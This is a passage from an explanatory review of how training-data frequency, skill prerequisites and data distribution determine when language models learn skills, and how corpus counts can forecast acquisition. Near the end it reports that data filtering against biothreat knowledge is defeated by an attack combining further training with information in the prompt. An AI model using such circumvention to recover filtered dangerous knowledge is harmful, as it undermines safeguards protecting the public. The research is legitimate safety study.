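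tᵢ = (1/η) · [Σⱼ (1 − 0.1^(pⱼ/pᵢ)) + 2.3 · N₀/pᵢ]

The sum is roughly the number of skills the network has learned by then, and the last term is the 1/p rule. Which of the two is larger depends on the amount of waste. The table applies the formula to two skills, the first of which helps on every example. It shows how many times as long the second takes to learn.

| Second skill rarer by a factor of | No waste (N₀ = 0) | N₀ = 0.01 | N₀ = 0.1 | 1/p rule |
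|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 10 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 4.4 | 22 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 27 | 205 | 1,000 |

The Domino model is the extreme case, with no waste and with each skill far rarer than the one before. The network then learns one skill at a time and spends the same time t₀ on each, so it finishes the n-th skill at n·t₀. If frequencies fall as k^(−(1+α)), the 1/p rule instead gives a finishing time proportional to n^(1+α). With α = 0.4, the finishing time for the hundredth skill is 100 times that for the first in the Domino model and about 630 times under the 1/p rule.

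The quantization model and the Domino model also predict different loss curves. If excess loss falls with parameters with exponent α, it falls with training steps S as S^(−α/(1+α)) in the quantization model and as S^(−α) in the Domino model. The original fit of the Chinchilla law gave exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, and a later reanalysis of the same results put the data exponent at 0.37. With a parameter exponent of 0.34, the quantization model predicts 0.25 for data and the Domino model predicts 0.34, so the reanalysis favours the Domino model. Liu and colleagues don't claim that the Domino model fully describes real training. When they trained networks on 500 parity tasks with several settings of Adam, the exponents for the best settings tended to fall between the two predictions.

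The Domino model's central assumption also fits a power law poorly. With α = 0.4, the hundredth skill is only 1.4% more frequent than the next, so the network would learn many such skills at nearly the same time.

The optimizer can also change the order in which skills are learned when the network lacks room for all of them. Liu and colleagues simulated 40 skills in 10 dimensions with the Lion optimizer. Lion tended to learn a skill completely or not at all, and which skills it learned was partly random, so it missed some frequent skills and learned some rarer ones.

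### Skills that build on other skills

In a second version of the three-answer parity experiment, the third task used all four bits from the first two tasks. Its answer was 1 when exactly one of the other two answers was 1. The network began to learn it right after mastering the first two, and far sooner than it had learned the third task in the first version, which used four unrelated bits. Liu and colleagues conclude that the network must have used the first two skills, at least implicitly, to learn the third. All three tasks again had the same frequency, so frequency predicts neither the order in which the network learned them nor the difference between the two versions.

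A prerequisite reverses the order when the more basic skill is the rarer one. If examples of a skill teach the model nothing until it has learned the prerequisites, and the skill then needs τ more exposures, its acquisition time is roughly

t = (time at which the last prerequisite is learned) + τ/p

Suppose that τ is 1,000, that skill A appears in 1 example in 1,000, and that skill B builds on A and appears in 1 in 100. The model learns A after a million examples and B after 1.1 million. The 1/p rule predicts that the model learns B after 100,000 examples, which is too low by a factor of 11 and would place B before A.

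Liu and colleagues simulated chains of prerequisite skills by making the learning speed of each skill in the Resource model depend on the level of its prerequisites. In one chain of three skills, each more frequent than the one before it, the simulated network learned the rarest first and the most frequent last. This shows the effect prerequisites would have, but because the researchers specified the dependence themselves, we can't infer from it how often natural skills have prerequisites.

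The order of learning also depends on whether a skill requires all of the skills below it or only some. In another simulation, seven skills formed a hierarchy in which each higher skill required only one of the two below it. The seventh skill, at the top, was not the last to be learned, because the network could learn it without first learning all the skills below it.

In 2025, Michaud and two co-authors found that, on a synthetic task with skills arranged in a hierarchy, networks sometimes had to train on a broad range of tasks to learn one narrow skill within that range. Training on the narrow skill alone raises its frequency to 100%, but it also removes the simpler examples that would have prepared the network for it. A network can therefore learn a skill later when that skill is more frequent in the training data.

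### Ninety-one tasks in ten language models

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* tests whether language models also learn skills in an order set by how the skills build on one another. Its Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis is that models learn skills in a stable order that is similar across models, with simple skills learned before the combinations that use them.

The researchers wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, turning "run" into "running", naming a country's capital and solving short arithmetic problems. They made another 38 by combining operations, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", or translating "hola" into English and spelling the result backwards as "olleh". They tested ten models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, at about 20 checkpoints each. They counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed 80%.

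The models first learned copying and simple questions about whom a pronoun refers to, then changes of case and word endings, then translation, and finally the more difficult tasks and combinations. Across the 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between acquisition orders averaged 0.81. It was 0.87 for two 7-billion-parameter models, Amber and Crystal, although Amber trained mostly on ordinary language and Crystal on much more computer code.

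The agreement depends on how the researchers define learning:

| When a task counts as learned | Average correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first passes 80% | 0.81 | 0.64 to 0.93 |
| Accuracy passes 80% and stays there for three checkpoints | 0.79 | 0.60 to 0.96 |
| Accuracy first passes 50% | 0.86 | 0.60 to 0.96 |
| Accuracy first reaches 50% of the model's best on that task | 0.53 | 0.09 to 0.87 |
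| Accuracy first reaches 80% of the model's best on that task | 0.50 | 0.08 to 0.77 |

The researchers argue that the relative thresholds are misleading because a weak model can reach half of its own best score without being good at the task. That is reasonable, but the fixed thresholds may also exaggerate the agreement. Tasks that a model never learned all tie for last place, so two models that fail at the same tasks look more alike.

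The evidence that the model learns parts before combinations is weaker. In 54 of 76 cases, the model learned a combined task no earlier than its parts. In 19 it learned the combination before one of the parts, and in three before both. All three involved finding the first letter. The simple version of that task uses a whole phrase, such as "the cat went up the tree", while the combined versions start from a single word, so finding the first letter may have been harder on its own than in the combination.

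#### Predicting a task from the model's internal states

The researchers predicted the learning curves of combined tasks as follows:

1. Give the model prompts for each task, keep those it answers correctly, and average its internal state at the point where it is about to answer. This average represents the task.
2. Leave out one combined task and measure how similar its representation is to that of every other task.
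3. Use those similarities to combine the other tasks' accuracy curves into a predicted curve for the missing one.

The R² of these predictions averaged 0.68 to 0.84, depending on the model. It is the squared correlation between the predicted and actual curves, so it can be high when a predicted curve has the right shape but the wrong level. A prediction that was always half the true accuracy would have an R² of 1. The average error in accuracy was between 7 and 20 percentage points. Predicting from only the simple tasks increased this error by 13.5 points on average, which suggests that combined tasks share something that their parts don't capture.

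This method can't forecast a skill that no model has learned yet. It needs correct answers to represent the task, and it needs the accuracy curves of similar tasks over the same run. It could still spare researchers from testing every task at every checkpoint.

#### The missing control for frequency

The study did not count how often the tasks appear in training data or otherwise control for frequency, so frequency alone could explain the order it found. The models all trained largely on text from the same sources, so an order set by frequency would also be stable across them. A combination also tends to be rarer than its parts. For example, "RUNNING" is rarer than "running", and "gninnur" hardly ever occurs.

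One way to separate the explanations is to count how often each task appears in the training sets of Amber and Crystal, then check whether the tasks that moved earlier in the learning order also became more frequent. If tasks kept their places despite large changes in frequency, difficulty or composition would be the better explanation. A more decisive test would be to add a combination of skills to the training data at a higher frequency than its parts and see which the model learns first.

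### Does uneven data speed up learning?

The order and timing of learning can also depend on how examples are distributed within a skill. Chan and colleagues asked models which of two countries is larger, and varied this distribution while keeping the share of comparison sentences fixed.

Researchers trained models with 163 million parameters on natural text mixed with sentences stating which of two countries is larger. At each checkpoint, they used a regression to predict the model's choices from three factors: which country had been mentioned more often in training so far, which came first in the question, and which was larger. They measured each factor's importance by how much worse the regression did without it.

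With 0.1% comparison sentences, the models first favoured the more familiar name, then favoured a position in the question, and began to use the true areas at around step 2,500. With 1%, they began to do so within the first 1,000 steps. With 0.01%, they never did. Chan and colleagues interpret this as a critical density below which a model doesn't learn the task. But the 1/p rule predicts learning at around step 25,000 with 0.01%, and the runs lasted only 7,560 steps, so the models may not have trained for long enough.

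The researchers then kept the share at 0.1% and made the number of mentions per country roughly equal in the natural text, the comparison sentences or both. The most mentioned country appeared 6,800 times as often as the least mentioned in the original mixture, and 11 times as often when both parts were evened out. In that condition, the early preference for familiar names nearly disappeared, and the models learned to compare areas sooner than in any other. Models can therefore learn the same skill at different times even when its frequency is the same.

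The model probably didn't learn this by memorising country pairs. In a separate run with 1% comparison sentences, the researchers left a fifth of all pairs out of training, and the model came to use the true areas about as much on those pairs as on the ones it had seen.

Zucchet and colleagues (2025) seem to have found the opposite. They trained models on invented biographies and also saw distinct phases. The models first learned overall statistics, such as which birthplaces are common. Performance then stayed flat for a while, before the models began to recall facts about individuals. During the plateau, they developed the internal machinery for looking up a fact from a name. Uneven data, in which some people appeared much more often than others, made this plateau shorter. (Chan and colleagues cite this result the wrong way round, as a benefit of balanced data.)

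Both findings can hold because they concern different moments in learning. Suppose a model reads one biography per step, each about one of 1,000 people, and must read about a person 50 times before it can recall anything about them. If everyone appears equally often, the model reaches 50 exposures for all of them at about step 50,000. If 100 of the people get half the biographies, the model reaches 50 exposures for each of those 100 at step 10,000, but takes until step 90,000 to do so for the other 900. The plateau therefore ends five times as early with uneven data, but the model takes almost twice as long to reach the point where it can recall something about everyone.

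Comparing two people requires facts about both. With uneven data, only 1% of random pairs contain two common people, so a test on all pairs would show almost no benefit at step 10,000. Evenly distributed data would do much better on that test by step 50,000. Country comparisons resemble this test because they cover every country, including rarely mentioned ones.

With uneven data, a model can also improve its accuracy on the comparison task by favouring the more common name, which doesn't help when all names are equally common. Even late in training on uneven data, Chan and colleagues' models were more accurate when the right answer was the more frequently mentioned country.

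This reconciliation is plausible but untested. To check it, researchers would have to measure both the first recalled facts and the accuracy of comparisons in the same runs, with even and uneven data.

### Counting every use of a skill

Many of these reversals arguably come from miscounting. A skill's frequency is the share of examples on which it helps, so if skill B uses skill A, every example of B also counts as an example of A, and A can't be the rarer of the two. In the earlier example, A appears alone in 0.1% of examples and inside B in another 1%, for a total of 1.1%. That is more than B's 1%, so frequency correctly predicts that A is learned first.

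The reply works if A helps the model on B's examples before the model has learned the rest of B. In Minniti and colleagues' combined parity tasks, a network that knew one part could answer half the questions with certainty, so examples of the combined task help to teach that part.

Counting examples of a combined task as exposures to its parts fails for the parity task that Liu and colleagues built from two others. The answer is 1 when exactly one of the two parts is 1, so a network that has learned only one part does no better than chance. Examples of the combined task therefore don't help it learn either part alone. Suppose skill A is one of the parts and appears alone in 0.1% of examples, while skill B is the combined task and appears in 1%. If learning A takes 1,000 exposures, counting both kinds of example predicts that the model learns A after 91,000 examples. It would actually take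 a million, because only the examples of A alone help.

So whether a use should count depends on what the model already knows, which changes during training, and on how the model solves the problem. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* makes clear that its lists of parts describe how the researchers built the tasks, not how a model carries them out. A model might learn to produce "RUNNING" directly, without first forming "running" and then capitalising it. Examples of the combination would then teach it little about either step.

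Counting every use of a skill also can't correct for difficulty. In the version of the experiment that included the task with four unrelated bits, neither that task nor the two-bit tasks were part of any other task. Their total frequencies were equal, but their acquisition times were far apart. Counting every use also can't explain why a fixed share of comparison sentences taught the skill sooner when countries appeared equally often.

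The reply can be tested if researchers decide before training starts which uses count. With planted tasks, they can remove the examples of B and see whether the model learns A later. If it doesn't, the uses of A inside B were not helping. For a few natural skills, a rule fixed in advance may be enough to count the uses. Copying helps whenever a name or phrase recurs in a document, for example, and software can count repeated phrases.

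Explaining a rare skill's early learning by its hidden uses is untestable when researchers choose those uses after seeing the result, because they can then explain either outcome. For example, models learn to copy random strings such as "gTpigTHK" very early, although almost none of those strings occur in the training text. Researchers can explain this by pointing to all the other places where copying helps. If models had learned to copy late, researchers could have said that most repetition in text is predictable without copying.

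Researchers could instead study one trained model to work out which skills use which others, then use the resulting counts to predict the learning order in another model. The counts would still have to predict that order better than simply assuming that the second model will learn the tasks in the same order as the first.

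## What can be forecast by counting the training data?

Researchers can count the training data to roughly predict the order in which a model will learn skills and to identify facts that appear too rarely for it to learn. To forecast when a model will learn a skill, or how large a model must be to learn it, they also need results from training runs.

### From counts to acquisition times

A forecast of acquisition time takes four steps:

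1. Count how often the skill helps in the training data, and divide by the size of the data to get its frequency.
2. Choose calibration skills, whose acquisition times researchers have already measured in an earlier run or earlier in the same run. Count them in the same way.
3. Plot acquisition time against frequency on logarithmic scales, fit a straight line and extend it to the frequency of the new skill.
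4. Leave out some of the calibration skills, forecast them from the rest and see how far off the forecasts are.

Exact words and phrases are easy to count with software. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) used infini-gram, a tool that returns the number of times any sequence occurs in a corpus, to count sequences of one to five words in The Pile and in OpenWebText, a smaller collection of web pages. It then compared the counts with the predictions of models trained on each corpus.

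The fitted line has the form

t = C · p^(−b)

where t is acquisition time, p is frequency and C is a constant. The 1/p rule sets b to 1, but Michaud and colleagues measured about 0.81 on their parity puzzles. Suppose that a model learns a skill with frequency 10⁻⁵ at step 2,000. The two exponents then give these forecasts for rarer skills:

| Frequency | Step forecast with b = 1 | Step forecast with b = 0.81 | Ratio |
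|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 20,000 | 13,000 | 1.5 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 200,000 | 83,000 | 2.4 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 2,000,000 | 540,000 | 3.7 |

The 1/p rule predicts that a model trained for 143,000 steps, the length of the Pythia runs, won't learn the skill with frequency 10⁻⁷. With the lower exponent, the model should learn it a little past the halfway point of the run.

A researcher can't estimate b from one calibration skill, and may estimate it poorly from two. Suppose b is 0.81, so a skill with frequency 10⁻⁴ should take about 310 steps. If the model learns one of the two calibration skills 1.2 times too early and the other 1.2 times too late, because one is slightly easier than the other, the forecast for the skill at 10⁻⁷ is either 33,000 or 208,000 steps, depending on which was learned too early. That range includes the forecast from the 1/p rule, so the researcher can't tell from these two skills which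 exponent is right. If the researcher waits until the model has learned a skill with frequency 10⁻⁶, at about step 13,000, and uses that skill with the one at 10⁻⁴, the range narrows to between 58,000 and 120,000 steps, but less of the run is left to predict.

Counting errors harm the forecast only when they differ between skills. If a search overcounts every skill threefold, the whole line shifts and the forecast stays the same. But if it overcounts the calibration skills threefold and the new skill tenfold, the forecast under the 1/p rule is too early by a factor of about 3.3.

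The table shows what each kind of forecast requires.

| Forecast | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Rough order of skills with very different frequencies | Counts |
| Which facts the text almost never states | Counts |
| Acquisition time | Counts, and a run with measured acquisition times, a similar batch size and the same optimizer |
| Threshold for learning a skill at all | Counts, and runs in which the model fails to learn some of the skills |
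| Model size needed | Counts, and runs at several model sizes |

Even in the second row, some cases are unclear. A fact with frequency 10⁻¹² appears about twice in two trillion tokens, and a model is unlikely to learn it. Counting can't show whether a model will learn a fact that appears 50 times, because that depends on the size of the model and on the rest of the data.

### Forecasting when models learn facts

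Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, used word counts to predict when Pythia models learn particular facts. For each fact, Picozzi measured how strongly the training text favoured the right answer over a wrong one in three ways: overall, after the preceding token, and after the preceding two tokens. For "the capital of France is", the first measure would compare how often "Paris" and "London" appear in the whole corpus, and the third how often each follows "France is".

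Picozzi measured acquisition by how much higher the model scored the right answer than the wrong one. He fitted the relation on one set of facts and applied it unchanged to others. He reports the errors on a logarithmic scale, and the table converts them into factors.

| Parameters | New facts | Typical error in acquisition time | Correct on whether the model had learned the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
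| 70 million | 178 | Factor of 1.7 | 79% |
| 160 million | 178 | Factor of 1.9 | 85% |
| 410 million | 300 | Factor of 1.9 | 81% |

The forecast from text statistics had an error of less than a factor of two, but for the largest model it was only slightly better than guessing the same acquisition time for every fact. Its error was 0.96 on Picozzi's scale, compared with 0.98 for the constant guess. The acquisition times of these facts evidently didn't vary much, which left little for counts to predict. Facts whose frequencies differed by factors of thousands would make a better test.

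Picozzi also found that two otherwise identical facts can take different times to learn. In an invented language, he varied how many preceding tokens a model had to consider before the text favoured one answer over the other. Learning took about 4.3 times as many steps with the longer context. In a second experiment with three model designs and two other invented languages, it took 1.75 to 2.86 times as many. A forecaster who counts only how often a fact appears would miss this difference.

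Picozzi also plotted the number of facts learned by the 70-million- and 160-million-parameter models against training step and against loss on held-out text. The two models' curves agreed much better by loss, typically differing by 2.1 facts out of 300, about a third of the difference by step. When applying a calibration from one model to a larger one, it may therefore be better to forecast the loss at which the larger model will learn a skill, then use its loss curve to estimate the step. However, the comparison covers only two small models, and the total number of facts learned is easier to predict than when a model will learn any particular one.

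### Forecasting how fast the loss falls

Other researchers have tried to predict the average loss from statistics of the text. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) start from the fact that words far apart in a text affect each other less than words close together. A model therefore needs more data to learn the longer-range relations.

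They measure how strongly tokens are correlated when they are n positions apart. The strength of the correlation falls roughly as n^(−β). In a sample of P tokens, chance alone produces apparent correlations of a size proportional to P^(−1/2). A model can learn to use a real correlation only if it is larger than this noise, so the longest useful distance, n*, is where the two are equal:

n* ≈ P^(1/(2β))

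The second measurement is how much the preceding text helps to predict the next token. The remaining uncertainty falls toward a floor as n^(−γ), where n is now the number of preceding tokens the model can use. Putting n* into this expression gives

excess loss ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

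| Text | γ | β | Predicted exponent | Excess loss left after a tenfold increase in data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 65% |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | 72% |

The loss curves of models trained from scratch on different amounts of each text agreed with these exponents over most of the range tested. This agreement is notable because the researchers didn't fit the exponents to the loss curves.

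The forecast still requires at least one well-trained model in addition to counts. Counts give β, but the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length, so most long sequences appear too rarely to estimate γ directly. Cagnetta and colleagues instead trained models and measured how their loss fell as the models used more of the preceding text. Other types of model gave similar results, including one that predicts from stored counts of word sequences, so it may eventually be possible to make the forecast without a neural network.

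In these experiments, the longest useful distance was only a few tens of tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues say it is an open question whether the theory applies to models trained on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 tokens or more. They also assume that a model quickly learns to use all the relations short enough to detect, and they don't expect shallow networks to do this.

In their theory, more data lowers the loss by letting a model use more distant words, whereas in the quantization model it does so by letting the model learn rarer skills. These explanations could overlap, since a particular long-range relation may also be a rare skill, but a correct exponent in one theory isn't evidence for the other. Neither exponent predicts when a model will learn a given skill.

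### How large a model do rare facts require?

Kandpal and colleagues plotted the accuracy of the BLOOM models against the logarithm of their number of parameters, using the questions from Natural Questions that had fewer than 100 relevant training documents. A straight line fitted the points closely (R² = 0.98). They extended it to estimate that a BLOOM model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match the accuracy of humans, or of a strong system trained for the task, on these questions. The estimate varied between model families and sets of questions, and the paper's introduction gives 10¹⁵ as an example.

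The close fit is weak evidence that the line can be extended that far. The largest BLOOM model has about 300 times as many parameters as the smallest, and the forecast is for a model almost six million times larger than the largest. Because accuracy depends on the logarithm of size, the forecast is very sensitive to the slope. If the line were a third steeper, the model would need about 50 times fewer parameters. The comparison with human accuracy also favored the people, who could read the relevant Wikipedia text while the models had to answer from memory.

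Later models are still less accurate on rare facts. *Head-to-Tail* (2023) divided people, places and other entities into three groups by popularity, and found that the accuracy of GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 was lower for each less popular group. GPT-4 correctly answered only 48% of general questions about the most popular group.

By 2026, models did much better than the BLOOM line would suggest, at least on other tests. Gemini 3 Pro both stored and recalled about 60% of Calderon and colleagues' facts from the least-viewed Wikipedia pages. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.43 out of 1 on the rarest topic in Smith and colleagues' test. Neither study used Kandpal and colleagues' questions or their definition of rare, so neither tests the forecast directly. But the results suggest that models can usefully recall uncommon facts with far fewer than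 10¹⁸ parameters. The forecast was for a larger BLOOM with nothing else changed, whereas developers also changed the training data and methods.

At the rate Kandpal and colleagues measured for the largest BLOOM model, five times as much text of the same kind would raise accuracy by about seven percentage points. They concluded that collecting more such text wouldn't solve the problem.

When Kandpal and colleagues added three Wikipedia paragraphs found by keyword search to each prompt, the GPT-Neo models no longer had low accuracy on questions about rare facts. A forecast based on training counts therefore applies to what a model can recall on its own, and may badly underestimate what it can do with a search engine.

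### Rare concepts in image models

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) found a similar relation in ten CLIP models, which match pictures with captions, and in 24 models that generate pictures from written descriptions. A "zero-shot" test uses categories for which a model has had no special training. The researchers suspected that models do well on these tests mostly because the categories are common in their training data.

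They listed 4,029 concepts from 27 tests and counted how often each appeared in five training collections. A concept counted as appearing only if the caption named it and image-tagging software recognised it in the picture. Captions alone would have been misleading because in 5% to 36% of the image-caption pairs, depending on the collection, the caption and the picture shared none of the listed concepts.

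Performance rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of frequency. For instance, if each tenfold increase in examples adds ten percentage points, going from 50% to 70% takes 100 times as many examples. The relation held after the researchers removed the 50 million training examples most similar to the tests, so near-copies of the test pictures are less likely to explain it. It also held for models trained entirely on artificial images and captions.

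Udandarao and colleagues then used the counts to choose 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog, the worm snake and the tropical kingbird, and predicted that models would do badly on them. When they tested 40 CLIP models, accuracy was up to 20 percentage points lower than on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. The counts came from open collections, but they also correctly predicted this weakness in the models trained on undisclosed data.

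Difficulty may explain part of the gap, because telling a tropical kingbird from similar birds is harder than recognising many ImageNet objects. The gap also narrowed among the more capable models, where each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts. The counts were a good guide to the weak spots, but couldn't be used to predict how long they would last as models improved.

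None of these researchers registered a forecast, before training began, of when a model would learn a skill. Picozzi used models that others had already trained, and Udandarao and colleagues predicted final performance. A forecast made in advance would be more convincing, because the forecaster couldn't adjust the search terms, the threshold for learning or the list of skills after seeing the results. It would also need to beat simple alternatives, such as guessing the same time for every skill or copying the order of learning from an earlier run.

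### Removing a topic to prevent a capability

If a model can't learn what its training data lacks, developers can try to prevent a dangerous capability by removing the relevant text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change. They used a public multiple-choice test about biology related to biological weapons as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

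A language model drew up a list of terms from about 24,000 documents on these topics. Software then flagged every training document that contained two or more of the terms. The strong filter removed all flagged documents, about 8.4% of the main training collection. The weak filter did the same for most of training, but in the final stage a small classifier checked the flagged documents and kept those it classified as harmless. It kept nearly half of them, which suggests that the word list alone removes a lot of harmless text. Running the classifier takes less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

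The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data, using 550 billion tokens for each model. The filtered models knew much less about the target topics and showed no decline in unrelated abilities. Even 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text didn't fully restore that knowledge, while methods that suppress knowledge after training failed after less than a tenth as much further training.

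This is strong evidence that removing text can prevent a model from acquiring knowledge, but the experiment compares ordinary exposure with almost none, so it doesn't show how much text developers have to remove. That amount probably depends on model size, since larger models can learn rarer facts. Suppose a filter misses 1% of the relevant text, which makes every fact on the topic 100 times rarer. The exponent Gu and colleagues measured implies that a model about 55 times as large can learn facts 100 times rarer. A model with about 380 billion parameters might then learn from the filtered data facts that a 6.9-billion-parameter model could barely learn from the full data. This is a rough extrapolation, but it suggests that developers should test a filter again when they build a much larger model.

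O'Brien and colleagues also found that the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, where a search tool might put it. Adding circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, gave some protection. But none of the defences they tested withstood an attack that combined further training with information in the prompt.

### Practical obstacles

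Forecasting and filtering both require finding the relevant text. This is feasible for virology, which has a distinctive vocabulary, but not for skills such as planning or persuasion, which can be learned from many kinds of text that no list of words identifies. Predictions from internal representations don't require counting, but they do require a model that has already learned the skill.

Undisclosed training data is a smaller obstacle to forecasting the order in which skills are learned than to forecasting when they are learned. Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents relevant to the same trivia questions in five text collections, and the rank correlations between the counts were 0.87 to 0.97. For GPT-3, whose training data OpenAI has not published, they scaled up the counts from OpenWebText to match the estimated size of the real dataset, and warned about the uncertainty. Between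 image collections, the correlations in concept frequency ranged from 0.63 to 0.97. An open collection can therefore replace an undisclosed one for separating common items from rare ones. It can't be used to detect that a developer removed a topic or included an unusual source many times.

Developers also change the mixture during training. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with more instructional and specialised material. If a topic made up 0.01% of the first part and 1% of the second, the model would see 50 million tokens on it in the first part and 500 million in the second, so 91% of the exposure would come in the last 9% of training. A forecaster who used the average frequency would predict that the model learns the topic much earlier than it does. The forecaster therefore needs to know the order of the data as well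 as its contents.

Counts from the web can also mislead when a developer trains on text written by other models. If the developer has a model rewrite one rare document a hundred times, the document's facts become a hundred times as common in the training data, but the web counts won't show this. Researchers can count words in model-written text such as TinyStories as easily as in Wikipedia, but even a correct count could overstate the effect of the rewrites, since a hundred versions of one document may teach less than a hundred independent documents.

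The procedure is harder to apply to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to successful attempts. The model produces its own examples, so how often it practises a skill depends partly on what it can already do. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of 100 attempts will usually contain no success to learn from, whereas if it solves the problem once in ten, the batch will contain about ten. Frequency can therefore rise as the model learns, and researchers cannot count it in advance. They could log the successes during a run to forecast the rest of it, but they could learn only which skills the model is likely to start with by counting the original training text.
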